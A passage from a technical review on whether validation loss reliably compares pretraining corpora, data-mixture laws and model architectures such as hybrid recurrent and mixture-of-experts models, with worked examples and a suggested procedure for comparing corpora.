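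L₁ ≈ K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is a model's loss on the dataset it trained on, and L₁ is its loss on the other dataset. E₀ and E₁ are the lowest values these losses could reach with unlimited training on the first dataset. K and κ are fitted constants.

Suppose E₀ is 2.0, E₁ is 1.5, K is 0.9 and κ is 1.5. Lowering L₀ from 3.0 to 2.6 lowers L₁ by 0.48, but a further drop to 2.2 lowers it by only 0.34. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw diminishing returns like these for models trained on text with little code and tested on pure code. For the loss on correct answers to benchmark questions, κ was usually below 1, so each further drop in training loss brought a larger gain.

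E₁ was often well above the loss that a model could reach by training directly on the second dataset, even when the two datasets were as similar as SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus. Training longer on one dataset may therefore never make up for text that the dataset lacks.

A formula of the same shape relates the losses of two models trained on different datasets, if the models have the same number of parameters and training tokens. A team that has already fitted a scaling law to 88 models on one corpus can therefore train eight small models on a new corpus, use them to fit the formula, and translate the law. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the translated laws explained about 99% of the variation in loss among all 88 models on the new corpus. Laws fitted to the eight new runs alone explained between 45% and 97.5%, depending on the corpus.

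They also predicted the losses of models with 3.3 billion parameters trained with 20 times the largest compute used in the fit. The conversions were off by 1.2% to 1.6% for the loss on HellaSwag answers, but by 10% to 18% on ARC-Easy. They suspect that bad estimates of the irreducible losses cause most of the failures. Where the conversion between two datasets holds, it also implies that the best model size for a given amount of compute is the same for both. The best sizes were roughly the same across the six datasets.

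### What changes the relation

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test whether every model follows the same conversion from web-text loss to benchmark loss. If every model did, the training data wouldn't matter for comparisons. The researchers plotted each checkpoint's loss on one dataset against its loss on another. The checkpoints from one training set-up fell on a single curve, with the better models further down it. The researchers then changed one part of the set-up, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve or formed a new one.

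They trained Llama-style transformers and Mamba models on up to about 20 tokens per parameter, and added public GPT, Llama and Mamba models. Mamba models carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They tested the models on held-out text from five corpora and on the correct answers to ten benchmarks.

| What changed | Settings compared | Shift in the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, the Pile | Large |
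| Tokeniser | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Moderate |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT, Mamba | Slight |
| Model size | 59 to 420 million parameters | Negligible |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimiser settings | Two learning rates, schedules and weight decays | Negligible |

Models trained on the Pile and on a deduplicated version of it followed the same curve, so removing copies doesn't necessarily change the curve. Less intuitively, two versions of GPT-2's tokeniser that differ in how they mark the start and end of a text gave visibly different curves.

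A setting that causes a "negligible" shift in the curve can still matter. A better learning rate, for example, can lower the loss a lot by moving the model further down the same curve. With the data and tokeniser fixed, a team can therefore choose the run with the lower validation loss and expect a lower loss on benchmark answers too. But two models trained on different data can have equal loss on C4 and quite different losses on those answers.

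The evidence on optimisers is narrower than the table may suggest. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared only settings of AdamW, because most of their runs with the older Adam failed to converge. They did not test Muon, which reached a lower loss in Wen and colleagues' largest runs but did not score higher on benchmarks. The curves also describe the loss on correct answers, not accuracy. One Mamba model followed its curve closely on ARC-Challenge but never did better than guessing.

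### Mixture laws

Several methods use loss to choose the proportions of web text, code, books and other sources in the training data. They train small models on different mixtures, measure each model's loss on the same target text, and fit a formula that predicts this loss from the proportions. They then train the large model on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

In the law of Ye and colleagues, the loss on domain i is

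Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ·exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ·hⱼ)

where hⱼ is the share of source j in the training data. The constant tᵢⱼ describes how source j affects domain i, and the more negative it is, the more that source helps. The method fits this law to small models and then uses ordinary scaling laws to extrapolate to more training steps and larger models. *Chameleon* puts its cost at 20 mixtures for each of four model sizes. In their main test, Ye and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from RedPajama. It did about as well as a model trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

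An invented example with two sources shows how much depends on the target. Let h be the share of code, with web text making up the rest, and suppose the fitted laws are

web loss = 2.6 + 0.5·e^(−2(1−h))

code loss = 1.0 + 0.8·e^(−3h)

Under the same laws, the best share of code depends on the weights in the target. If web text and code count equally, the average loss is lowest with 58% code. If web text counts for 90% of the target, the average loss is lowest with 14% code.

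The loss on one source depends on the proportions of all the others. Dai and Zheng (2026) offer a theory of why in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*. They assume that sources share basic skills such as grammar but differ in rarer, specialised ones. A model can learn only a limited number of skills, so the specialised skills compete for its capacity. For example, adding code makes programming skills more frequent, which leaves less room for rare facts from books.

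### RegMix

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, replace the hand-made formula with regression. They trained 512 models of only a million parameters each (not counting embeddings), on a billion tokens apiece. Each model had a different random mixture of 17 sources from the Pile. The simplest version of the regression is

target loss = w₀ + w₁h₁ + … + w₁₇h₁₇

but a program that builds decision trees did better because it could capture interactions between sources. It can score a million candidate mixtures in under ten seconds. Liu and colleagues average the best 100 to get the final proportions.

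When billion-parameter models were trained on 64 new mixtures for 25 billion tokens each, the predicted order had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true order, compared with 0.88 for the simple regression. The mixture the method recommended had the lowest loss. The 512 small runs together took about 2% of the compute of one billion-parameter run. Training many small models also helped more than training a few for longer, since 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

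The target was the loss on Pile-CC, the web pages in the Pile. Liu and colleagues found that loss on web text correlated most strongly with benchmark scores, more so than loss on sources with a reputation for quality, such as Wikipedia. In runs of up to 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the RegMix proportions beat human-chosen ones. They also matched or beat those from DoReMi, an earlier method that adjusts the mixture while a small model trains, and RegMix used a tenth of the compute.

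### Adding model size to the law

RegMix assumes that the order of mixtures stays the same as models grow. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, instead put the mixture, the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D into one formula:

L = E + 1/(Σᵢ Cᵢ·hᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

In this additive version, the mixture has its own term, so the best proportions are the same at every scale. A joint version also makes A and B depend on the mixture, which allows the best proportions to change with scale.

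Shukor and colleagues fitted both versions to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using 20 to 60 mixtures at each size, and predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The additive law's errors ranged from 0.31% on C4 to 4.45% on Wikipedia. Although the method is meant to avoid large experiments, the small runs took about four times as much compute as one of the 7-billion-parameter runs. Separate tests suggested that 10 to 20 mixtures would have been enough.

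They then used the additive law to choose mixtures for two different targets. One was the average loss over the seven training sources. The other was the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that developers use in post-training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of each mixture, along with two baselines:

| Mixture | CORE (median of a group of benchmarks) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
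|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for OpenHermes loss | 58 | 37 | 72 | 40 |
| Best for average loss | 56 | 32 | 72 | 40 |
| Equal shares | 53 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| SlimPajama's own shares | 52 | 25 | 71 | 43 |

Each of the two optimised models had the lowest loss on its own target, as expected. But the one with the lowest average loss was not the best on benchmarks, just as held-out training text was a poor guide for Yandex's Alice AI model. With only one model per mixture, the 2-point gap in CORE could be luck, but the 5-point gap on MMLU is more convincing.

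Shukor and colleagues assume that every source has unlimited new text. If the mixture calculated from a scaling law takes 20% of its tokens from a source with only 5 billion, a trillion-token run would go through that source 40 times, and the predicted loss would no longer apply.

### From mixture to benchmark score

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, also let the best mixture depend on model size, and add a step that converts losses into benchmark scores. They start from an observation about capacity. When they trained models of three sizes on mathematics and general knowledge, the drop in mathematics loss from the smallest model to the largest was 2.4 times the drop from the smallest to the middle one. For knowledge, it was 4.3 times. They infer that larger models divide their capacity differently between subjects, and derive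 the law

L = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ/(sᵢ^αᵢ·M^βᵢ)

M is the model size. The law treats the data as a mixture of a few hidden components, and sᵢ is the share of component i, calculated from the proportions of the sources. Five components gave the lowest prediction error.

A second formula predicts the accuracy on each benchmark:

accuracy = c + a/(1 + e^(k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + b))

The formula is the S-shaped curve used in earlier forecasts of benchmark scores, but its input is a weighted sum of losses on more than 200 validation sets instead of a single loss. Li and colleagues fitted it to 80 checkpoints, and its errors on 20 others were low. Because the formula has more weights than there were checkpoints to fit, very different weights could fit equally well, so it may be less reliable for data mixtures unlike those used in the fit.

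They applied the method to mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on higher-quality data. The fit used 66 runs, made up of 11 mixtures at each of six sizes. The largest models in the fit had 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active for each token, and the target model had 55 billion, with 1.2 billion active. On a weighted average of seven benchmarks, the target model scored as follows:

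| How the team chose the mixture | Weighted average | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-aware law | 53.2 | 45.1 |
| Shukor and colleagues' law | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Ye and colleagues' law | 51.9 | 35.3 |
| Search on small models, ignoring size | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| Search by people on the target model itself | 49.6 | 35.4 |

The law needed less than half the compute that the earlier laws did. Its lead over them in scores is less certain, because it depends heavily on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems but a weight of 15%. The 9.8-point gap on HumanEval accounts for the whole lead over Ye and colleagues' law, and five HumanEval problems would account for most of the lead over Shukor and colleagues' law. The lead over the mixture that people chose is more certain, because the new model also did better on every other benchmark.

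Under the fitted law, the best share of knowledge data rises with model size, while the shares of mathematics and code fall, so a mixture tuned on tiny models would contain too little knowledge data for a large one. Li and colleagues also found that, for the same compute, predictions were most accurate when most runs used the smallest and largest models.

Results from mixture methods don't always carry over to new settings. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attributes inconsistent results to badly estimated constants in the methods' formulas and proposes re-estimating them throughout training. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists limited transfer between models and between validation sets among the field's main unsolved problems.

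### How often small runs pick the better corpus

The best evidence on whether small experiments can rank corpora comes from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters, and three random seeds. Every configuration specified 100 training tokens per parameter. The corpora included well-known ones such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and variants made by changing the filters, removing code or mixing two corpora.

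For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, one study checked whether the corpus that produced the more accurate small model also produced the more accurate billion-parameter model. Accuracy was averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, and training one takes about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter model. Many of the roughly 60 wrong choices were probably close calls, since the accuracy of billion-parameter models trained on the same corpus varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

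Small runs predicted rankings much more reliably on some benchmarks than on others. Runs using a hundred-thousandth of the target compute could predict rankings on ARC-Easy, but small runs gave almost no information about BoolQ.

RegMix's rank correlation of 0.97 corresponds to about 93% of pairs in the right order, if the losses are roughly normally distributed. That is well above the 80% that Magnusson and colleagues found, but their task was harder and closer to the real decision. They predicted benchmark accuracy for corpora that developers might plausibly use, while RegMix predicted the loss on one fixed text, for random mixtures that ranged from none of a source to almost nothing else. Magnusson and colleagues also used benchmarks at both model sizes, measuring mostly accuracy and sometimes the probability of the right answers, so the 80% doesn't show how well validation loss would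 have done.

A comparison at one model size can't show whether one corpus will overtake another at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict this with eight methods that fit a trend for each corpus over several sizes and extrapolate it. None led to better decisions than a comparison at one size with the same compute. The trends often crossed, but it was hard to tell real crossings from noise.

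### Learning from public models

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, choose data without training any models for the comparison. They took 90 public language models and measured each one's loss, in bits per byte, on pages from tens of thousands of websites. For each site, they then calculated how closely the ranking of the models by loss matched their ranking on a benchmark:

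γ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ)·(rₖ − rₗ)

The sum is over all pairs of models k and l. The benchmark error of model k is yₖ, and rₖ is the model's rank by loss on that site, where rank 1 has the lowest loss.

For example, three models have benchmark errors of 50%, 40% and 30%. If their positions on one site are 3, 2 and 1, the three pairs contribute 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 4. If their positions on another site are 1, 3 and 2, the total is −2, so the method prioritizes the first site. It takes all the text from the highest-scoring site, then the next, until it has enough tokens. A small classifier trained on the selected pages can then pick similar pages from other sites.

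This seems at odds with the weak correlation that Patel, Reddy and colleagues found between web-text loss and hard benchmarks, but they averaged the loss over web text, whereas Thrush and colleagues look for the particular sites where the correlation is high. With so many sites, some will correlate well by luck. If 10,000 sites had no real relation to the benchmark, the highest correlation across 90 models would still be about 0.4. Even a real correlation doesn't prove that training on a site helps, because the models also differ in size and training method.

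Thrush and colleagues got stronger evidence by training 160-million-parameter models on the selected text. These models did better on all eight benchmarks than models trained on text from DSIR, a method that looks for text with similar word patterns to the target. They roughly matched models trained with a hand-designed filter, the best from an earlier competition-style study called DataComp-LM.

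### Data or better models?

Some comparisons aim to measure how much of the field's progress came from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public corpus and one public model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb, and the recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. They trained combinations of corpus and recipe with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

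Because the training corpora differed, they compared models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss. They ran several seeds to reduce the noise that the benchmarks added.

By this measure, a model trained on the 2019 corpus would need 12.0 times as much compute to match one trained on the 2025 corpus. The improvement in models was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in compute. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If they were fully independent, the combined gain would be equivalent to about a 44-fold increase in compute.

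The ratio may be quite different for frontier models. Patel and Han point out that many changes to models made larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, a benefit that barely shows up in small runs. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have more capacity and need far more text. A large run would have to repeat a strictly filtered dataset many times. Part of the 12-fold gain may also be specific to multiple-choice tests like these benchmarks, if the developers of recent filters used similar tests to measure which text improves model performance.

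### A procedure for comparing corpora

A team choosing between corpora can still use loss for much of the work:

1. Choose the target text before training anything. It should cover what the finished model is for, come from outside all the candidate corpora, and stay fixed. Remove copies of it from every corpus.
2. Decide how much each domain in the target counts, and write the weights down.
3. Train a model on each corpus at two sizes, for example 150 and 600 million parameters, with the same tokeniser, the same number of tokens per parameter and a few seeds.
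4. Compare the losses domain by domain, then the weighted average.
5. Check whether the gap between the corpora grows or shrinks with size.

Suppose models trained on corpus A have a lower average loss than models trained on corpus B, by 0.030 nats at 150 million parameters and by 0.012 at 600 million. The gap shrank by 0.018 when the model became four times larger. If it shrinks by the same amount with each further fourfold increase, B will overtake A at about 1.5 billion parameters, so B is probably the better choice for a 7-billion-parameter model. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, so the team should train a third before relying on it.

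If the models trained on one corpus have a lower loss in every important domain, at both sizes and by more than the variation between seeds, the team can drop the other corpus without running benchmarks. The team needs benchmarks when each corpus wins in some domains and a modest change in the domain weights would change the overall winner, or when the order changes between sizes. Benchmarks are also needed if one corpus contains much more question-and-answer text, or if someone used the target text to design a filter, because the loss may then reflect familiarity with the format or the target.

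Even when one dataset gives clearly lower validation loss, the team should run one benchmark comparison between it and the runner-up before the full training run. The comparison should use several seeds and the largest model size the budget allows, on benchmarks where models of that size score well above chance.

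## Comparing different architectures and training objectives

If two models share their data and tokeniser but differ in architecture, validation loss is a fair measure of which one predicts text better. It can still lead a team to the wrong choice, because the architecture with the lower loss in small runs may have the higher loss in the full run, and two architectures with equal loss may have different abilities.

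### Scaling curves that cross

Suppose a team fits these curves to small runs of two architectures, where x is compute as a multiple of the smallest run:

loss of A = 1.80 + 2.0x^(−0.10)

loss of B = 1.80 + 2.2x^(−0.12)

| Compute, x | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.800 | 4.000 |
| 10 | 3.389 | 3.469 |
| 100 | 3.062 | 3.066 |
| 1,000 | 2.802 | 2.760 |
| 10,000 | 2.596 | 2.528 |

The curves cross where x^0.02 = 2.2/2.0, which gives x = 1.1^50, or about 117. A team whose runs span a factor of 100 in compute would find A ahead at every budget. The gap shrinks from 0.200 to 0.004 over that range, which suggests that the curves may cross but doesn't locate the crossing precisely. If the exponents differed by 0.015 instead of 0.020, the curves would cross at 575, and if they differed by 0.025, at 45.

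In the best-known early study of this problem, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best one changed with scale. At the smallest size, a variant, the Evolved Transformer, had a loss of 2.45, slightly better than the standard transformer's 2.47. At the largest size, its loss was 1.55, worse than the standard transformer's 1.49. The loss of the Performer, which uses an approximation of attention that takes less compute, fell only from 2.23 to 2.16 between two sizes, while the standard transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61.

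However, an architecture can appear to scale poorly because its settings were poorly chosen. The largest Switch Transformer in the study had a higher loss than the next size down, which Tay and colleagues attribute to the way they scaled it up.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them. A recurrent network reads text in order and carries a summary of it forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

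Within the transformer family, by contrast, undoing four improvements made since 2017, such as newer activation functions and position encodings, raised the loss but barely changed how fast it fell as compute increased. Small runs can rank changes like these reliably, although the evidence comes from models with at most 29 million parameters. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. A team should therefore test the combination it plans to train.

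### Recent tests of recurrent and hybrid models

Newer recurrent layers train much more efficiently than LSTMs, and many developers now mix them with attention layers in hybrid models. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer, a purely recurrent model built from Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid with three of these layers for every attention layer. They trained each at seven sizes from 60 million to a billion parameters.

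In the fitted curves, the recurrent model had the lowest loss at small sizes and the hybrid at medium and large ones. To reach a loss of 2.474, a recurrent model with a billion parameters would need about 22% more tokens than a transformer of the same size, but one with 70 billion would need about 40% fewer. The hybrid would need fewer tokens than the transformer at both sizes.

These projections are uncertain. At 10²² FLOP, the hybrid's predicted lead over the transformer is 0.042 nats, but the 95% interval runs from a lead of 0.14 to a deficit of 0.06. Merrill and colleagues got much narrower intervals by giving all three architectures the same exponents. That assumption removes the main reason that scaling curves cross, so the narrow intervals are little evidence about whether these curves cross. Better evidence comes from their full-size runs, where the 7-billion-parameter hybrid reached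 a loss of 2.14 and the comparable transformer, Olmo 3, reached 2.17 after training on slightly more tokens.

The best ratio of linear-attention to full-attention layers may also depend on scale. Linear attention is a variant that needs less computation than full attention. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), a report on the Ring-linear models, fitted separate curves for different ratios and found that seven linear-attention layers per full-attention layer worked well at high compute budgets. One of the two models uses that ratio, and the other uses four to one.

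Extrapolating to unlimited resources is riskier still. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) fitted loss against compute and found that it would level off at 0.58 for its hybrid and 0.64 for a transformer. But when it fitted loss against training tokens, the two limits were nearly the same, which implies that the transformer would eventually catch up.

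*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard test for new architectures. The team trains the new architecture and a baseline on the same data at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. If the new one looks better, they train a billion-parameter version on 150 billion tokens. The test measures model size in FLOP per token, because architectures differ in how much computation they do per parameter. The version that uses the least compute trains one model per budget with the baseline's settings, and takes about a tenth of the compute of the billion-parameter run. This version favours the baseline, since the new architecture may need different settings.

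Wang and colleagues prepared two baselines, a hybrid based on Qwen3.5 and a model based on Olmo 3, which mixes full attention with attention to nearby tokens only. The laws fitted to the small runs predicted that the hybrid's loss would be 0.026 nats lower at a billion parameters. The hybrid's actual lead was 0.050 nats, about twice the prediction. Tuning may have contributed to this discrepancy, because they tuned the large run's settings for the hybrid and reused them for the other model.

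### Equal loss, different scores

Two models in Tay and colleagues' results had the same loss, 1.61, but performed differently after fine-tuning. A standard transformer with 738 million parameters scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. A Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, scored 68.0 with 2.9 billion parameters. A later study, *LLMs on the Line*, found that architecture only slightly changed the relation between losses, but it compared fewer kinds of model.

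Recall from context is the best-understood case. Suppose a long document introduces an engineer as "Marta Okonkwo" and mentions "Marta" again 5,000 words later. An attention layer stores an entry for every earlier token, so it can find the first "Marta" and retrieve what followed. A recurrent layer has to keep the name in a fixed-size summary, along with everything else that might matter. The fixed size saves a lot of memory. Merrill and colleagues calculate that, for 32,000 tokens of text, one full-attention layer stores 512 mebibytes and one of their recurrent layers stores about 1.

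Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, measured what this costs in loss. They trained attention models and several attention-free alternatives on the Pile, then picked out tokens that complete a word pair seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for 82% of the average gap between the attention models and the others. Here are the losses of two models with about 360 million parameters, one of them RWKV, a recurrent design:

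| | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| RWKV | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |

RWKV's loss on recall tokens is 0.65 nats higher than the attention model's. Recall tokens make up 6.4% of all tokens, so this adds 0.042 nats to RWKV's average loss, slightly more than the whole gap between the two models. If RWKV had predicted the other tokens better by a further 0.03 to 0.04 nats, the two models would have had the same validation loss, but RWKV would still have been far worse at recall. More parameters did not solve the problem either, since an attention model with 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Hyena, another attention-free design.

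Arora and colleagues closed most of the gap by adding a little attention to an attention-free model, and today's hybrid models use the same idea.

### Where hybrids stand in 2026

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a full-attention model with six hybrids. In each hybrid, half the layers used full attention and the other half used either a recurrent method or attention to a window of nearby tokens. The fitted curves for loss on C4 web pages nearly overlapped. On a measure of perplexity designed for long texts, the models differed widely early in training and then converged.

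These hybrids used distant text mainly through their full-attention layers. When Qiao and colleagues limited those layers to roughly the nearest 2,048 tokens, long-text perplexity rose sharply, while the same limit on the other layers made little difference. The hybrid with a 2,048-token window was the slowest to learn long-range retrieval. They think the window already contained enough text for most predictions, so training did little to make the full-attention layers use text from further back.

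Models can therefore look alike on ordinary loss and short benchmarks but differ greatly on RULER, a set of retrieval and related tasks in long texts. These models have 0.22 billion parameters:

| Model | Average of 19 short benchmarks | RULER, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 38.1 | 25.1 |
| Hybrid with 128-token windows | 38.0 | 35.3 |
| Same hybrid, no position encoding in full-attention layers | 37.9 | 44.8 |

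Removing the position encoding barely changed validation loss. At 0.66 billion parameters, the first hybrid no longer beat full attention, but the version without position encoding still beat it by almost 6 points.

Recurrent layers also have abilities that attention lacks. Merrill and colleagues trained a small transformer, a small recurrent model and a small hybrid of the two to predict the result of short programs. When a program repeatedly updated its variables, the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of updates grew, while the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect. When a program stored a long list of values and looked one up, the recurrent model got worse as the list grew. Only the hybrid handled tasks that combined repeated updates with lookup.

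At full size, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. Despite its lower loss, the hybrid scored worse than Olmo 3 on code straight after pretraining (17.1 to 19.6), though it scored better on mathematics (27.0 to 23.3). After further training on higher-quality data, it led in all five groups of benchmarks. When both models used the same method to extend their context, the hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9.

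Hybrids are now a mainstream choice. Qwen3.5 uses three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer, and so does Yandex's Alice AI model.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model splits parts of the network into many alternatives, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Each mixture-of-experts layer in the Alice AI model has 512 experts, of which ten process any given token, plus one that processes every token. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters and usually lowers the loss, but hardly changes the compute per token.

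In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) found that the extra parameters in a mixture-of-experts model help mostly with memory. In a test of memorising invented phone books, a mixture-of-experts model that used 42 million parameters per token beat an ordinary model with ten times as many. But adding experts helped little with finding the shortest path through a network of 50 points, and making the model wider helped more. They also proved that a one-layer model below a certain width cannot solve some graph problems, however many experts it has.

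Among models trained on about 65 billion tokens of general text or mathematics, mixture-of-experts models answered more factual questions correctly than ordinary models with the same validation perplexity, and did about as well on reasoning. In these experiments, loss was a fair guide to reasoning but underestimated the factual knowledge of the mixture-of-experts models.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that a model with lower validation loss can be worse at mathematical reasoning. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, training and validation loss fell, and results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved. On GSM8K mathematics problems, however, the loss on reference answers fell at first and then rose, and accuracy could fall. Among models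 with the same training loss, those that used more compute per token reasoned better. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra compute when answering removed the pattern.

A team that chose the number of experts by validation loss would therefore have added too many for mathematics. This may be partly because the larger models in the study had too little data. Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, which for 125 billion tokens means a model of about 6 billion parameters. The Alice AI model trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, so the result is weak evidence that a model like it has too many experts.

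### Flat and sharp minima

Models with the same architecture and the same loss can still have different abilities. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used simplified datasets on which models could reach the lowest possible pretraining loss. Downstream performance changed when they trained for longer after the loss had stopped falling, used a larger model, or changed the training algorithm, even though the loss stayed the same.

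Their explanation is flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Suppose two models both have a loss of 2.00, and a small random change to the weights raises one model's loss to 2.01 and the other's to 2.30. The first model is at a flatter minimum. In their experiments, flatness correlated strongly with downstream performance among models with equal loss. They also proved that the noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches, steers language models towards flatter minima. This could explain why longer training helps after the loss has levelled off.

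Liu and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes score about the same at equal loss. But the models that Liu and colleagues studied had reached the lowest possible loss, so their loss could not fall further even if the models improved. Large language models trained on web text are still well above their irreducible loss, so improving the model can usually lower the loss further. Flatness may matter more when the training algorithm changes, as in the optimiser comparisons where a lower loss did not improve benchmark scores.

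### Losses that measure different things

Some training objectives produce a loss or perplexity that isn't comparable with an ordinary language model's. An ordinary model predicts tokens from left to right, and multiplying the probabilities it gives each token yields the exact probability of the text. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens and can generate the same text by filling positions in many orders. Adding up the probabilities over every order is impractical for long texts, so researchers usually report an upper bound on the true loss.

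Take a text of two tokens. Suppose a diffusion model gives the text a probability of 0.20 if it fills in the left token first and 0.05 if it fills in the right one first. If it picks the order at random, the true probability is the average, 0.125, and the loss is 1.04 nats per token. The usual bound averages the logarithms instead:

−(ln 0.20 + ln 0.05)/4 = 1.15

Judged by the bound, the diffusion model would look worse than an ordinary model with a loss of 1.10, even though the ordinary model's true loss is higher. *DUEL* (2026) proposes scoring masked diffusion models by exact likelihood instead of the bound. Estimates of the bound are also noisy, because they depend on which tokens are randomly hidden. Hiding the same tokens for every model reduces the noise in a comparison.

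Even an exact loss would not show which kind of model is more useful. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Uniform-state diffusion, a variant in which the model corrects randomly replaced tokens, beat both masked diffusion models and ordinary autoregressive models on GSM8K despite having a worse validation perplexity. They conclude that perplexity is informative within one family of diffusion models but can be misleading across families. A model with a worse perplexity may also be preferable because it generates text faster.

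The validation loss of a model such as BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, isn't directly comparable to that of an ordinary language model. In "She poured the tea into her ___ and took a sip", the words after the gap make "cup" easier to guess. The loss also depends on how many words are hidden, since hiding half of them removes more clues than hiding 15%. Because BERT predicts the hidden words separately, its loss isn't the negative log-probability of the whole text. To compare the two kinds of model, a team has to test both on the same tasks.

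Even two ordinary language models can have training losses that include different terms. For example, developers of mixture-of-experts models often add a penalty to the training loss for sending too many tokens to the same experts. A comparison should use only the prediction loss on held-out text.

### Small drops in loss that bring real gains

Loss is still useful for choosing between similar architectures. When Yandex developed its Alice AI model, it tested Block Attention Residuals on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Normally, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. With this change, later layers instead take a combination of outputs from earlier blocks of layers, weighted differently for each token. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, the loss fell by about 0.017, and scores rose by about 3 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version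 of MMLU, and by 4.9 points on GSM8K.

Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling formula implies that lowering the loss by 0.017 at 10²² FLOP would take about 35% more compute. When Yandex also replaced Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention, a related recurrent layer, the loss fell by about 0.02 and the MMLU-Pro score rose by 5 points.

The gains carried over only partly to a larger experiment. Yandex trained models with the old and new architectures on 2 trillion tokens each, using the same data and training settings. The new architecture raised the average score on MMLU-Pro by 3.3 points and on programming by 2.8 points, but lowered the mathematics average by 0.7 points.

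### Checks before choosing an architecture

If the gap between the two architectures' losses shrinks as compute grows, a team should use the data to estimate the range of compute in which the losses could cross, and compare that range with the planned budget. In the example at the start, the range is 45 to 575 times the smallest run's compute, so a final run at 300 times would fall inside it. The team would then need to test both architectures at a larger scale or choose for another reason, such as memory use.

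Splitting the loss by token type can reveal weak recall with almost no extra computation, because the evaluation program already calculates a loss for every token. Following Arora and colleagues, the team can label tokens that complete a rare word pair seen earlier in the text. It can also group these tokens by how far back the pair appeared, since a recurrent model may recall a name from 200 tokens ago but not from 10,000.

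Loss by position shows whether a model makes use of long texts. Here are two invented models with the same average loss on documents of 16,000 tokens:

| Position in the document | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 tokens | 2.700 | 2.620 |
| Next 6,000 | 2.500 | 2.480 |
| Last 8,000 | 2.450 | 2.485 |
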